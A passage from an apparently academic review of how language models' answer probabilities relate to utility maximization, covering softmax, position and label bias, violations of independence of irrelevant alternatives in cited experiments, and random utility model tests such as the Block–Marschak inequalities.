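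Holtzman and colleagues corrected for rare wordings by dividing each answer's probability by its probability after a generic lead-in. On a test of common sense, this raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model from 61.0 to 66.7 percent. The corrected score ranks answers better, but it is not the probability that the model gives the answer, so it can't be used as a choice probability in a stochastic choice function. The more common solution is to list lettered options in the prompt, so that their wordings no longer compete as outputs. But a letter stands for tea only in a prompt where tea has that letter, so its logit depends on tea, the letter and the position together.

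A model may or may not treat two wordings of an answer as one option. When Rajput and colleagues added a paraphrase of a wrong answer to the list, the right answer's probability fell only slightly, from 0.66 to 0.64. The paraphrase took its share from the original wording, as a duplicate should, but it got only a third of their combined probability instead of half.

### When two descriptions are one option

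*Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) retells an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple. Offered the two apples, the guest politely takes the small one and leaves the big one for the host. These choices form a cycle. The cycle disappears if taking the small apple when a big one is available counts as a different option from taking it when the alternative is an orange.

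Redescribing the options seems right for the polite guest, but the philosopher John Broome saw that it can go too far. If any difference in circumstances makes a new option, every cycle can be redescribed away and transitivity rules out nothing. Broome called this the emptiness problem. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the same point about the extreme case, where each option is an entire history of behavior. Any history maximizes a utility function that ranks it above all others.

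Whether a language model's choices can refute utility maximization depends on how its options are defined. Suppose a model picks whichever of two drinks comes first in the prompt nine times in ten. If the options are tea and coffee, this looks like a failure of utility maximization, since the odds of tea to coffee are 9 to 1 in one order and 1 to 9 in the other. But if "tea listed first" and "tea listed second" count as different options, and likewise for coffee, the two prompts have no option in common. Utilities of 2.2 for either drink in first place and 0 for either in second then fit the choices. Other utilities would fit any other pair of probabilities, so no data on the two drinks could refute utility maximization under this definition.

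More drinks restore some content, depending on how finely we divide the options. Three drinks make six ordered pairs, and so six probabilities to explain:

| What counts as an option | Free numbers under softmax | Predictions left |
|---|---|---|
| The drink | 2 | 4 |
| The drink, with one fixed bonus for first place | 3 | 3 |
| The drink in a given position | 5 | 1 |
| The drink on a given prompt | 6 | 0 |

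The data don't determine which row to use. Sen (1993) argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can judge whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms. Broome offered two rules for distinguishing outcomes. One distinguishes outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. The other allows any distinction but requires indifference between outcomes that don't differ in that way. Tea's place in a list normally gives no reason to prefer it, so a model that favors the first option listed is at fault under either rule.

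An experiment by Buchanan and Foster directly tests Broome's second rule. They showed models the same portfolio twice, once as A and once as B, and asked for a choice. A chooser indifferent to position would pick each half the time, but most of the models were far from an even split.

James Dreier thought Broome's rules too strict and would distinguish options by what the chooser cares about. If the guest cares about leaving the big apple, that distinction counts. Mamou objects to Dreier's test for this, which uses preferences between options that could never be offered together. Mamou also argues that standard decision theory assumes a description that already captures what matters to the agent. This is a problem for language models, because tests of these models are partly meant to find out whether anything matters to them in this sense. In practice, the researcher has to decide what the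 options are before looking at the results.

Sometimes the list of options carries information. Suppose a prompt asks whether to offer a guest coffee or hot milk, and a second version adds caffeine-free tea. The addition suggests the guest may be avoiding caffeine, a good reason to shift from coffee to milk. The odds of coffee over milk then change, so IIA fails, even though the purpose of the choice may be the same in both prompts. Experimenters can reduce this risk by adding options that give no information about the others.

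One compromise is to let presentation change utilities only in a limited way. *Frame-Dependent Random Utility* (Cheung and Masatlioglu, 2025) studies shoppers who see some products with a badge such as "best-seller". In its model, a badge can raise the utility of the product that carries it and affects nothing else. Suppose 70 percent of shoppers buy product a when nothing has a badge, 45 percent when either b or c has one, and 10 percent when both do. These figures are inconsistent with the model. Each badge alone draws 25 percent of shoppers away from a, so the two together can draw away at most 50 percent, and at least 20 percent should still buy a. The fixed bonus for first place in the table is the same kind of restriction.

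### Models that reason before they answer

When a model writes out its reasoning first, the probability of answer a to question q is

P(a | q) = Σ P(c | q) × P(a | q, c)

where the sum runs over every text of reasoning c that the model might write. Suppose half of these texts argue for tea and end with a 0.99 probability of "tea", and half argue for coffee and end with 0.99 for "coffee". The choice is a coin toss. The final log odds, though, are always 4.6 in one direction or the other, and a researcher who recorded them after one run would report a strong preference.

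*The Cost of Reasoning* had models that answer questions about images reason and answer repeatedly with everything they had written still in context. After one round, the probability of the answer was already close to one. By then the softmax mostly reflects what the reasoning has concluded. In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) tracked the answer probabilities of sixteen models by stopping the reasoning at various points and sampling many continuations from each. In one case, 12 was the most probable answer at first, but 18 later became more probable. Only the distribution from before the reasoning starts describes the model's choice from the menu, because the later ones describe a choice that is already partly made.

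Switching the reasoning off doesn't recover that distribution. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) distinguishes the probability of an answer without thinking from its average probability over thinking texts, and the two can differ. Buchanan and Foster's results for models that answer immediately therefore may not hold for the same models with reasoning on.

Choice probabilities averaged over reasoning texts can violate IIA even if the choice after each text follows Luce's rule exactly. Suppose half the texts lead to weights of 8 for tea, 1 for coffee and 1 for juice, and the other half to weights of 1, 1 and 8, whatever the menu. When the menu is tea and coffee, the model picks tea with probability 0.69, so the odds of tea over coffee are 2.3 to 1. When juice is added, the model picks tea with probability 0.45 and coffee with probability 0.10, so those odds rise to 4.5 to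 1.

For these models, the evidence has to come from final answers. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) records only each model's final choice and presents every pair in both orders, with random identifiers in place of fixed labels. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) likewise keeps only the letter that follows the reasoning. But each answer is a single draw, and estimating odds takes many draws. In the tea example, the odds nearly double, but with 100 answers from each menu, the difference in tea's share against coffee would typically be less than two standard errors.

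## Do the odds survive reordering, relabelling and added options?

The odds usually change when options are reordered, relabelled or added. Adding an option to a prompt tends to shift the odds between the existing options, even if the new one gets almost no probability. The model's top choice usually stays the same when one option is clearly better, but it often changes when two are close. Reordering the list has similar effects.

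### Twelve models choosing portfolios

Buchanan and Foster tested seven open-weight models, whose logits they could read directly, and five proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each prompt offered two or three portfolios, with expected returns from 2 to 18 percent and standard deviations from 10 to 55 percent, and the model answered with a single letter. They couldn't get probabilities from the OpenAI and Anthropic models, so they asked those models each question 20 to 50 times and counted the answers. They scored every model from 0 to 1 on each of six conditions for a stable preference.

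| Index | What the model faced | What a score of 1 means | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | All the pairs | All probability goes to the option labels | 0.758–1.000 |
| Reflexivity | The same portfolio as A and as B | Each label gets half | 0.000–0.836 |
| Monotonicity | One portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | The better one is always more probable | 1.000 |
| Continuity | Small steps from a portfolio worse than a reference to one better than it | The preference switches somewhere on the way | 1.000 |
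| Transitivity | The three pairs among three portfolios | If a beats b and b beats c, a beats c | 0.857–1.000 |
| IIA | A pair, then the same pair plus a portfolio worse than both | The odds within the pair don't change | 0.122–0.920 |

Monotonicity, continuity and transitivity depend only on which of two portfolios is more probable. Each test is a pass or a fail, and the index is the share of passes. Reflexivity and IIA depend on the probabilities themselves. A 60–40 split between identical portfolios scores 0.8 for reflexivity, because the index is 1 minus the gap between the two shares. If D is the change in the log odds between the first two portfolios when the third joins them, the IIA index is

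2 / (1 + exp(|D|))

The score is 1 if the odds stay the same and 0.5 if they change by a factor of three. The lowest score, 0.122 for Google's Gemma 4, corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 15.

Position had a large effect. When both options were the same portfolio, nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1 for reflexivity, and GPT-4o gave one of the two labels more than 99 percent on average. To separate position from content, Buchanan and Foster showed each pair in both orders and took half the difference between the first option's log-odds leads. Suppose a model favors portfolio X over Y by 1 unit of log odds, and being listed first adds 2 units. X then leads by 3 when it is first, and Y leads by 1 when it is first. Half the difference is 1, the original preference for X. The correction works as long as being listed first adds the same amount in both orders.

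The model in this example prefers X by the corrected score, but its more probable answer is whichever portfolio comes first. All the indices except completeness and reflexivity use corrected scores, so they describe an average over two prompts, and a user who asks once may get a different answer.

### Is the ordering stable?

Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ordering of portfolios is relatively stable while the intensity of its preferences is not, and that the instability is visible only near indifference. Part of this contrast comes from the scoring, since the three indices near 1 ignore the size of the gaps and the two lowest depend on it. Some tests are also easy. In a third of the transitivity test's pairs, one portfolio was better on both return and risk. Still, the lowest transitivity score was 0.857, for Claude 4.5 Haiku, and a model choosing at random would score only about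 0.5, so the models do seem to have some kind of ordering.

A harder test is whether fixed utilities can also explain the sizes of the gaps. Buchanan and Foster fitted a utility that rises with expected return and falls with risk. In the open models, it explained 89 to 98 percent of the variation in corrected logit gaps on pairs chosen to make the estimates precise, but only 48 to 71 percent on randomly chosen pairs. The shortfall could mean that the utilities aren't fixed, or just that this formula for them is wrong.

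For the open models, they also counted how often the same position won in both orders, so that position alone settled the choice.

| Type of pair | Position settled the choice | Average size of corrected log odds |
|---|---|---|
| One portfolio better on both return and risk | 0% | 6.1 |
| Higher return against lower risk | 14% | 4.2 |
| About equal in utility | 42% | 1.8 |

This conflicts with a remark in the paper's main text that position bias occurs only between identical portfolios and so has no economic consequence. A preference is most needed when one portfolio has a higher return and the other has a lower risk, but in about one in seven such pairs, list order determined which portfolio the model chose.

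Rewording the question can also change the ordering. With the original wording, the utility fitted to Llama 3.1 8B ranks a return of 8 percent with a standard deviation of 20 above a return of 12 percent with a standard deviation of 40. With a more compact wording, the model's estimated risk aversion drops from 0.0091 to 0.0002 and the ranking reverses. Gemma 4's estimate stays between 0.0044 and 0.0050 across three wordings. The claim of a stable ordering is therefore much better supported for Gemma 4 than for Llama 3.1 8B.

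The IIA index penalizes decisive models. Llama 3.1 8B has the best score of the twelve models and Gemma 4 the worst, and their scores correspond to shifts in the log odds of about 0.16 and 2.7 when the inferior portfolio is added. But an extra percentage point of return moves the log odds by about 0.04 in Llama and 1.48 in Gemma 4, so adding the portfolio had roughly the effect of 4 points of return in Llama and 2 points in Gemma 4. When Buchanan and Foster trained three copies of a model that differed only in the scale of their log odds, the index fell from 0.948 to 0.496 as the scale rose from 1 to 4. For models that they could only sample, errors in the estimated odds tend to lower the index further.

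Across the twelve models, reflexivity and IIA scores in their results have a correlation of only about 0.24. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 0.000 for reflexivity and 0.802 for IIA, while Gemma 2 scored 0.797 and 0.327. This is thin evidence for their suggestion that position bias and sensitivity to added options are closely related, which they base on some models doing badly on both.

Their training experiments also show that a utility function can fit a model's pairwise choices almost perfectly while the model still violates IIA. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow two utility functions, one nearly risk-neutral and one more risk-averse. An early version of the training aimed only to match the utility gaps. The utilities then explained more than 99 percent of the variation in the model's pairwise logit gaps, but its IIA scores were 0.355 and 0.587. Adding penalties for changing the odds raised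 the scores to 0.948 and 0.800.

### Adding labels to a classifier

The most careful test of added options is the preregistered study by Rajput and colleagues, who made 299,463 calls to the commercial decision model Jev, asking it to assign topics to customer messages and news stories. For each text, the researchers paired the right label with the wrong label that Jev rated highest, measured the odds between them, and then added a third label. The third label was an unrelated topic, a random label from the same set, a label similar to the right or the wrong answer, or a paraphrase of the wrong answer. They tried all six orders of the three labels. They measured the shifts in odds on the 647 texts, about a quarter of the total, for which both original labels had a probability of at least 5 percent.

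Jev often gives slightly different probabilities when asked the same question twice, so the odds would appear to change even if the third label had no effect. The researchers therefore squared each change in the log odds and subtracted the amount expected from variation between repeated calls. The square root of the average remainder estimates the systematic shift.

In the customer messages, adding a label shifted the log odds by 0.20 to 0.52, depending on the label, compared with noise of 0.15 to 0.17. A shift of 0.20 multiplies or divides the odds by 1.2, and a shift of 0.52 by 1.7. Adding an unrelated topic shifted the log odds by 0.20 to 0.23, even though that topic took at most 0.1 percent of the probability. Replacing the label names with neutral ones such as "Option 37" and moving the topic into a description did not reduce the effect.

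Most of these shifts left the top choice the same and changed only the size of its lead. Across all the banking messages, adding an ordinary label changed Jev's top choice 5 to 6 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent when the researchers repeated the question unchanged. Adding a paraphrase changed it 15 percent of the time, though some of those changes may be switches to the paraphrase itself, which IIA allows. When the two original labels were close, the rates rose to 14 to 16 percent for ordinary labels and 31 percent for paraphrases.

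Longer lists shifted the odds more. With unrelated labels as padding, the typical shift was 0.26 with 4 options, 0.68 with 32 and 1.02 with 255, the last of which is a change in the odds by a factor of 2.8. Input length doesn't seem to be the cause, because putting up to 128 unrelated yes/no questions into the same call changed the right answer's average probability by less than 0.001.

### The paraphrase test

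A paraphrase of the wrong answer is close to a duplicate option, so it can tell Luce's rule from elimination by aspects.

| | Probability of the right answer (0.66 before) | Change in its log odds against the original wrong label | Change in its log odds against both wrong wordings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luce's rule | 0.49 | 0 | −0.69 |
| Elimination by aspects | 0.66 | +0.69 | 0 |
| Jev | 0.64 | +0.37 | −0.11 |

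Jev falls between the two because the two wrong wordings split their probability unequally. Labels that were merely similar to the wrong answer also took probability mainly from it, which moved the odds toward the right answer by 0.10. This is the similarity effect; an attraction effect would have moved the odds the other way.

Rajput and colleagues ran the same tests on two other systems. Kev-4B, which scores each label separately, nearly follows Luce's rule. Adding a paraphrase of the wrong answer lowered the right answer's log odds against the two wrong wordings combined by 0.56, not far from the 0.69 that Luce's rule predicts for an exact duplicate. Debreu objected to this effect of duplicates. Kev-4B's accuracy on close cases also fell from 0.747 with two options to 0.578 with 255, because every irrelevant label took a share of the probability. Jev's fell from 0.729 to 0.627.

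The other system, which puts all the labels in a prompt for the small language model Qwen3.5-4B-Base, was the furthest from Luce's rule. Paraphrasing caused large shifts in its log odds on individual texts, but these went in both directions and cancelled out, so the average shift was only −0.01. Reporting only average odds would therefore have hidden the violation.

Asking Jev a separate yes/no question about each label cut the shift to below 0.02. But picking the label with the highest probability of "yes" was 8.7 percentage points less accurate than asking Jev to choose from the list. Comparing the options directly seems to improve Jev's accuracy, even though it makes the odds depend on the list.

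Each customer message has a right label, so these odds are best read as forecasts, not as measures of preference. IIA is still a reasonable requirement for forecasts, since adding an unrelated topic to the list gives no information about which of two other topics fits the message. A violation makes the forecasts unreliable but doesn't show that anyone's tastes are inconsistent. The study matters for preferences because it shows how much a list of options can disturb the odds when taste is not involved. If the odds between two portfolios shift by a similar amount, the cause may be how the network processes lists rather than a change in how it values the portfolios.

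### Order and labels

Order effects are smaller in large models, at least on questions with right answers. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the right answer through all four positions in a large set of exam questions. When models answered immediately, the accuracy gap between the best and worst positions was 15.3 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap in most models, and it nearly disappeared in DeepSeek-V3.2's thinking mode. The improvement did not always carry over to other languages, and GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese even with step-by-step reasoning.

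Reasoning did not reduce the effect of option order in the portfolio experiment. When Buchanan and Foster asked four of the smaller open models to explain their reasoning before choosing, the average advantage of first place rose from 0.17 to 2.63 units of log odds in Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.72 to 2.13 in Gemma 2. In Qwen3 8B, a small advantage for the first option became a larger one for the second. This is probably because a model can reason its way to the right answer to an exam question wherever it appears in the list, whereas a tradeoff between return and risk has no right answer. The result may not hold for the thinking modes of larger models.

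Some preferences between arbitrary options survive a change of order. Alonso (2026), in *Arbitrary Choices Are Not Random*, asked 42 models to choose between pairs of ordinary words, such as "blue" and "red", in both orders. The first word won 67.5 percent of the time. Each word would have won half the time if position alone had decided the answers, but "sweet" beat "bitter" in 91 percent of answers and "quiet" beat "loud" in 87 percent. Word frequency in ordinary text explained only about 6 percent of the variation between pairs. A little context easily reversed these preferences. After a sentence about black coffee, the share of answers choosing "bitter" rose from 10 percent to almost 100.

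The order of options can outweigh features that matter to a buyer. In the shopping experiments of *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), a higher customer rating raised a product's chance of selection by 30 to 80 percentage points in 14 of 17 models. But in Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4.1 Nano, better ratings could not overcome the effect of order.

*CCD-Bench* (2025) found much weaker order effects when 17 models chose among ten answers to 2,182 dilemmas, with each answer reflecting the values of a different group of cultures. If position had no effect, each group's answer would have been listed first in about 10 percent of the cases where it was chosen. The highest actual share for any group was 15.6 percent. These figures pool all 17 models, so a bias toward early answers in one model could hide a bias toward late answers in another.

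A model that favors the first option may be responding to its position or to the letter A. Swapping the portfolios, as Buchanan and Foster did, can't separate the two because the first portfolio is always labeled A. They also report that random labels made no meaningful difference, which suggests that position was responsible in their experiment. But *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites work in which label bias was stronger than position bias. It also cites a finding across 43 models that a preference for "A" persisted when the options were in random order. Researchers therefore need to vary the labels and the order separately.

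### When an added option reverses a choice

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) describes a test in which a model that judges written answers ranks A, B and C, and then A, B and D. The model fails only if it reverses the order of A and B. Many violations of IIA would pass this test, because the odds between A and B can change without reversing their order. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives an illustration from a survey question about how important family is in life. With "not at all important" on the list, a model might give "very important" 84 percent and "not very important" 7 percent. Without it, the figures might be 75 and 15. The odds drop from 12:1 to 5:1, but the top answer stays the same. Oddly, "very important" becomes less likely in this example when a competing option is removed.

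Long lists often change the top answer. Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, gave models between 5 and 160 candidate answers. As the list grew, the right answer's lead over its strongest rival shrank, and in some cases the rival overtook it. Luce's rule allows this, since a longer list can contain a stronger rival. But the researchers also split the list into small groups and had the model choose a winner from each, then choose among the winners. If every candidate had a fixed score and the model took the highest, the same candidate would win either way. With 160 candidates, splitting the list raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by about 20 percentage points, so its scores must depend on which candidates are on the list or where they appear. In a separate test with the same rivals each time, the right answer was harder to recover when it came later in the list.

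Language models can also show the attraction effect, although Jev did not. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 act as recruiters and found that adding a decoy candidate made the models more likely to choose the candidate who was better than the decoy. Warning the models about the effect did not remove it. *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models* (Xie, Huang and Busemeyer, 2025) found similarity, attraction and compromise effects in several GPT models, as well as a repulsion effect, in which a decoy makes the option that beats it less likely to be chosen. Jev may have shown only the similarity effect because sorting messages into topics doesn't require weighing several qualities against each other, as choosing a candidate does and as the laptop and camera experiments did.

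Context can reverse choices even when the options and their order stay the same. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, asked 12 models, including GPT 5.4, to choose between standard and premium versions of everyday products. They added a sentence that presented the purchase either as a treat or as a practical matter. The average model chose the premium version more than twice as often when the purchase was presented as a treat, and the effect was largest where the choice was close without the added sentence. Some of these sentences give the model a good reason to choose differently, since a buyer who is considering an upgrade probably cares more about quality, but others don't. For example, paying with a gift card instead of from a checking account raised premium choices by 36 percent, although the buyer kept any unspent money in both cases. Price and quality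 still had the expected effects. On average, doubling the premium version's relative price cut its share by 15 percentage points, and doubling its relative quality raised its share by 44 points.

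## Random utility models and the test for them

Random utility models (RUMs) describe choosers who always pick the available option with the highest utility, though the utilities can vary from one occasion to the next. Softmax comes from one such model, which adds a particular kind of noise to fixed utilities. The general version allows any noise that doesn't depend on which options are available, but choice data can still contradict it.

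### Softmax from maximization

Softmax results if a chooser adds independent Gumbel noise to the utility u(x) of each option x and takes the option with the highest total. The standard Gumbel distribution has a mean of 0.58, a standard deviation of 1.28, and a longer tail on the right. The probability of a value below z is exp(−exp(−z)). The psychologists Holman and Marley showed in the 1960s that choices with this noise follow Luce's rule on every menu.

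The proof rewrites the comparison of totals as a comparison of waiting times. If a waiting time Y is exponentially distributed with mean 1, then −log Y has the Gumbel distribution. The total for option x is therefore u(x) − log Y(x), which equals log(v(x)/Y(x)) with v(x) = exp(u(x)). So the option with the smallest Y(x)/v(x) has the highest total.

We can think of Y(x)/v(x) as the time at which option x's alarm clock rings, with the chooser taking whichever option rings first. The clock for x rings at time t with density v(x) exp(−v(x)t), and the clock for another option y is still silent at that time with probability exp(−v(y)t). Multiplying these together and integrating over all times gives

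p(x, A) = ∫ v(x) exp(−t Σ v(y)) dt = v(x) / Σ v(y)

where both sums run over every option on menu A, including x. If tea has utility 1 and coffee 0, tea's clock runs 2.718 times as fast, so it rings first with probability 0.73.

A program that samples from a language model can follow this recipe literally, by adding a Gumbel random number to each logit and outputting the token with the highest total. This method is called the Gumbel-max trick. Other programs divide the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment per token, with lengths equal to the softmax probabilities, then draw a single random number and output the token whose segment contains it. Both methods give the same probabilities, so it is impossible to tell from the outputs which one a program used.

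In Thurstone's theory, the noise is a fluctuation in how a person perceives the options. When a language model answers immediately, the network computes practically the same logits each time it receives the same prompt, and the answers vary because the decoder samples at random. Even if the logits were utilities, the noise would not be in the model's evaluation of the options.

The choice of sampler also affects whether individual answers come from a ranking. Suppose the weights are 3 for tea, 2 for coffee and 1 for juice on every menu, and we reuse the same random numbers on two menus. With Gumbel noise, one ranking of the totals determines both choices. With segments in the order tea, coffee, juice, the number 0.55 selects coffee when all three drinks are available but tea when only tea and coffee are, and no ranking allows both choices. Both samplers still follow Luce's rule exactly. *Irrational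 Random Utility Models* (Caliari and Petri, 2024) shows more generally when choosers who maximize nothing can produce the same probabilities as maximizers.

### Why pairs cannot identify the noise

When Luce published the choice axiom, he noted that its predictions for pairs are almost the same as those of Thurstone's model with normal noise. In a choice between two options, only the difference between their noise terms matters. Adams and Messick had shown in 1957 that a model with independent, identically distributed noise matches Luce's rule on pairs if and only if this difference has a logistic distribution.

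The difference between two Gumbel variables is logistic, but so is the difference between two Gumbel variables with their signs reversed. A menu of three can separate these cases. In this example, we set the utilities so that tea beats either of the other drinks with probability 0.73 and coffee and juice are even:

| Noise | Tea over coffee | Tea over juice | Coffee over juice | Tea from all three |
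|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Normal | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Gumbel with the sign reversed | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

A person choosing among tea, coffee and juice picks tea only if its utility beats both of the others with the same draw of its noise. The probability of this depends on how the tea-coffee and tea-juice utility differences vary together, which we can't learn from choices between pairs.

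Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, proved that among models that add independent noise from one distribution to fixed utilities, only Gumbel noise (up to its location and scale) gives Luce's rule on both pairs and triples. If only pairs are considered, other distributions also give Luce's rule, including some that are neither Gumbel nor its mirror image, though Yellott doubted that anyone would want to base a theory of choice on them.

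The theorem requires the noise terms to be independent. Without that assumption, we couldn't identify the noise distribution from choices, because adding the same random amount to every option's utility makes the noise terms correlated and changes their distribution but doesn't change any choices.

Paired comparisons alone can't establish that a chooser's noise is Gumbel. In 1969, the biologist Richard Dawkins published a large set of paired comparisons that Luce's rule, Thurstone's model and Dawkins's own threshold model all fit very well. The threshold model gives the same choice probabilities as exponential noise on pairs, but no independent-noise model of this kind matches it on triples. Even with triples, the differences between models can be small. Separating the 0.58 and 0.60 in the table by two standard errors takes about 2,400 answers, even if we know the pair probabilities exactly.

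Asking for the worst option as well as the best gives more evidence about how a chooser decides. Suppose a chooser forms the same noisy totals for both questions and names the lowest total as the worst. This is equivalent to reversing the signs of all the totals and choosing the highest, so the Gumbel noise is reversed too and the answers about the worst option break Luce's rule. Yellott points out that these answers can still follow the rule if the chooser reverses only the utilities and then adds ordinary Gumbel noise. Softmax sampling can work this way because the program adds the noise after the network has processed the question.

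Yellott also found a weaker requirement that singles out Gumbel noise. If one tray holds a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and another holds k identical servings of each, the probability of taking coffee should arguably be the same from either tray. With independent noise for every serving, only the Gumbel distribution guarantees this. The highest of k Gumbel variables also has a Gumbel distribution, shifted up by log k, so all three drinks get the same shift and their odds don't change.

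The calculation gives each copy its own noise, which is hard to defend in Debreu's example because someone in the mood for Beethoven should want either recording.

### From noise to rankings

The general RUM drops the fixed utilities and the particular noise distribution. It assigns a probability to every strict ranking of the options, draws one ranking on each occasion, and selects the highest-ranked option on the menu. The probability of choosing x from A is

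p(x, A) = Σ μ(r)

where μ(r) is the probability of ranking r and the sum runs over the rankings that place x above everything else on A. The probabilities μ must stay the same whatever the menu.

Luce's rule is a special case of a random utility model (RUM), since sorting the Gumbel totals gives a ranking. With weights of 3 for tea, 2 for coffee and 1 for juice, the ranking tea, coffee, juice has probability 3/6 × 2/3 = 1/3. Only special versions of the random utility model imply IIA, such as the one with independent Gumbel noise, although Buchanan and Foster describe IIA as an implication of the model itself. Debreu's music lover violates IIA but still fits a RUM in which Debussy comes first half the time and last the other half, with a coin toss deciding the order of the two Beethoven recordings.

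Blocking tokens as a language model writes also produces choices that fit a RUM, for any network. Suppose we draw Gumbel noise in advance for every token at every point the text could reach, so that the possible next tokens at each point have a ranking. We then rank two complete answers by comparing their next tokens at the point where they diverge. Under blocking, the program follows the highest-ranked token that can still lead to a permitted answer, so it always arrives at the highest-ranked permitted answer. In the earlier city example, New York ranks above Boston whenever "New" ranks above "Boston". This happens with probability 0.6, which is also the probability of New York when New Jersey is blocked. Because even an untrained network would pass a RUM test under blocking, only menus listed in the prompt can provide an informative test.

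### Regularity and the case of three options

Every RUM satisfies regularity, which means that adding an option to a menu never raises the probability of choosing any option already there. If a ranking puts tea first on a menu, tea stays first when other options are removed. Adding juice can therefore lower the probability of choosing tea but can't raise it.

The attraction effect violates regularity. For example, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose a candidate more often after an inferior candidate was added to the list. The illustrative survey question about family also violates regularity, because adding "not at all important" to the list made "very important" more likely.

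For three options, regularity is also enough for a RUM to fit. The earlier example of a careless tea drinker shows why. This person chooses the better drink from any pair with probability 0.85, and from all three drinks chooses tea with probability 0.80 and the others with 0.10 each. When juice joins tea and coffee, tea's probability falls from 0.85 to 0.80. The missing 0.05 has to come from rankings in which tea beats coffee but loses to juice, and the only such ranking is juice, tea, coffee. The same subtraction gives the probability of every ranking:

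| Ranking | Drop in probability that reveals it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tea, coffee, juice | Coffee, when tea joins coffee and juice: 0.85 − 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Tea, juice, coffee | Juice, when tea joins coffee and juice: 0.15 − 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Coffee, tea, juice | Tea, when coffee joins tea and juice: 0.85 − 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Coffee, juice, tea | Juice, when coffee joins tea and juice: 0.15 − 0.10 | 0.05 |
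| Juice, tea, coffee | Tea, when juice joins tea and coffee: 0.85 − 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Juice, coffee, tea | Coffee, when juice joins tea and coffee: 0.15 − 0.10 | 0.05 |

The six results add up to 1, because the probabilities on the three pairs total 3 and we subtract each probability on the menu of three twice. They also reproduce the original choice probabilities. A RUM therefore fits whenever none of the six is negative, which is what regularity requires. If laptops A and B split the choices evenly and adding D raised B's share to 0.6, the ranking D, B, A would need a probability of 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1.

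### Why four options need more

With four options, data can satisfy regularity and still fit no RUM. Suppose someone chooses between tea, coffee, juice and water as follows, and splits evenly on every menu not shown:

| Menu | Tea | Coffee | Juice | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea, coffee | 0.50 | 0.50 | – | – |
| Tea, coffee, juice | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | – |
| Tea, coffee, water | 0.40 | 0.30 | – | 0.30 |
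| All four | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Adding a drink never raises the probability of choosing another, so regularity holds. Adding juice to tea and coffee lowers the probability of choosing tea by 0.10, so the rankings in which tea beats coffee but loses to juice have a total probability of 0.10. The same is true for water. Adding both can therefore lower tea's probability by at most 0.20, so someone with these rankings should choose tea from all four drinks with probability at least 0.30, but the probability in the table is 0.25.

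The economists H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak found the general form of this condition in 1960. For every menu D and every option x in D, a RUM requires

Σ (−1)^(|E| − |D|) × p(x, E) ≥ 0

where the sum runs over D and all the larger menus E that contain it, and |E| is the number of options in E. The calculation starts with the probability of choosing x from D, subtracts its probabilities on menus with one more option, adds those on menus with two more, and so on. The result is the total probability of the rankings in which x beats everything else in D and loses to everything outside D, so it can't be negative. For tea on the menu of tea and coffee, the table gives 0.50 − 0.40 − 0.40 + 0.25 = −0.05.

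In 1978, Jean-Claude Falmagne proved that these Block–Marschak inequalities are sufficient as well as necessary when the data cover every menu. *Random ordering models and flow polytopes* describes a later proof by Samuel Fiorini that treats the problem as flow through a network whose nodes are sets of options. Each route runs from the empty set to the full set, adding one option at a time from the lowest-ranked to the highest, so every route corresponds to a ranking.

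The Block–Marschak sum for x and D is the flow from D without x to D. The flow into each intermediate set equals the flow out of it. If no flow is negative, we can split the total into routes from the empty set to the full set, and each route's share is the probability of the corresponding ranking. Requiring every flow to be nonnegative gives 12 inequalities for three options, 32 for four and 2,359,296 for 18.

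### Different rankings behind the same choices

With four or more options, even knowing the choice probabilities on every menu may not be enough to determine the probabilities of the rankings. Suppose one chooser has the ranking tea, coffee, juice, water half the time and coffee, tea, water, juice the other half. A second chooser has the ranking tea, coffee, water, juice half the time and coffee, tea, juice, water the other half. Both choose tea over coffee half the time, choose juice over water half the time, and always choose a hot drink over a cold one, so their choice probabilities are the same on every menu.

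The choosers differ in whether a liking for tea goes with a liking for juice or for water. No single choice reveals this, because they never choose juice or water when tea or coffee is on the menu. In the network, every route passes through the set of juice and water, and swapping the steps after that point doesn't change any flow. There are also too few choice probabilities to determine the ranking probabilities in general, since 24 rankings have 23 free probabilities but four options provide only 17 independent choice probabilities. So even if a RUM fits a language model's choices, we can't necessarily say which rankings the model uses, or how often.

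### Testing with missing menus

Experiments usually cover only some of the possible menus. *Revealed Stochastic Preference* (Stoye, 2019) gives a short proof of a test that works for any collection of menus. The test adds up the probabilities of a list of events, such as choosing tea from a menu of tea and coffee. The list may repeat events. Under a RUM, the total is the average, over rankings, of the number of listed events each ranking makes true, so it can't exceed the largest number that a single ranking can make true. If every possible list passes, some distribution over rankings fits the data.

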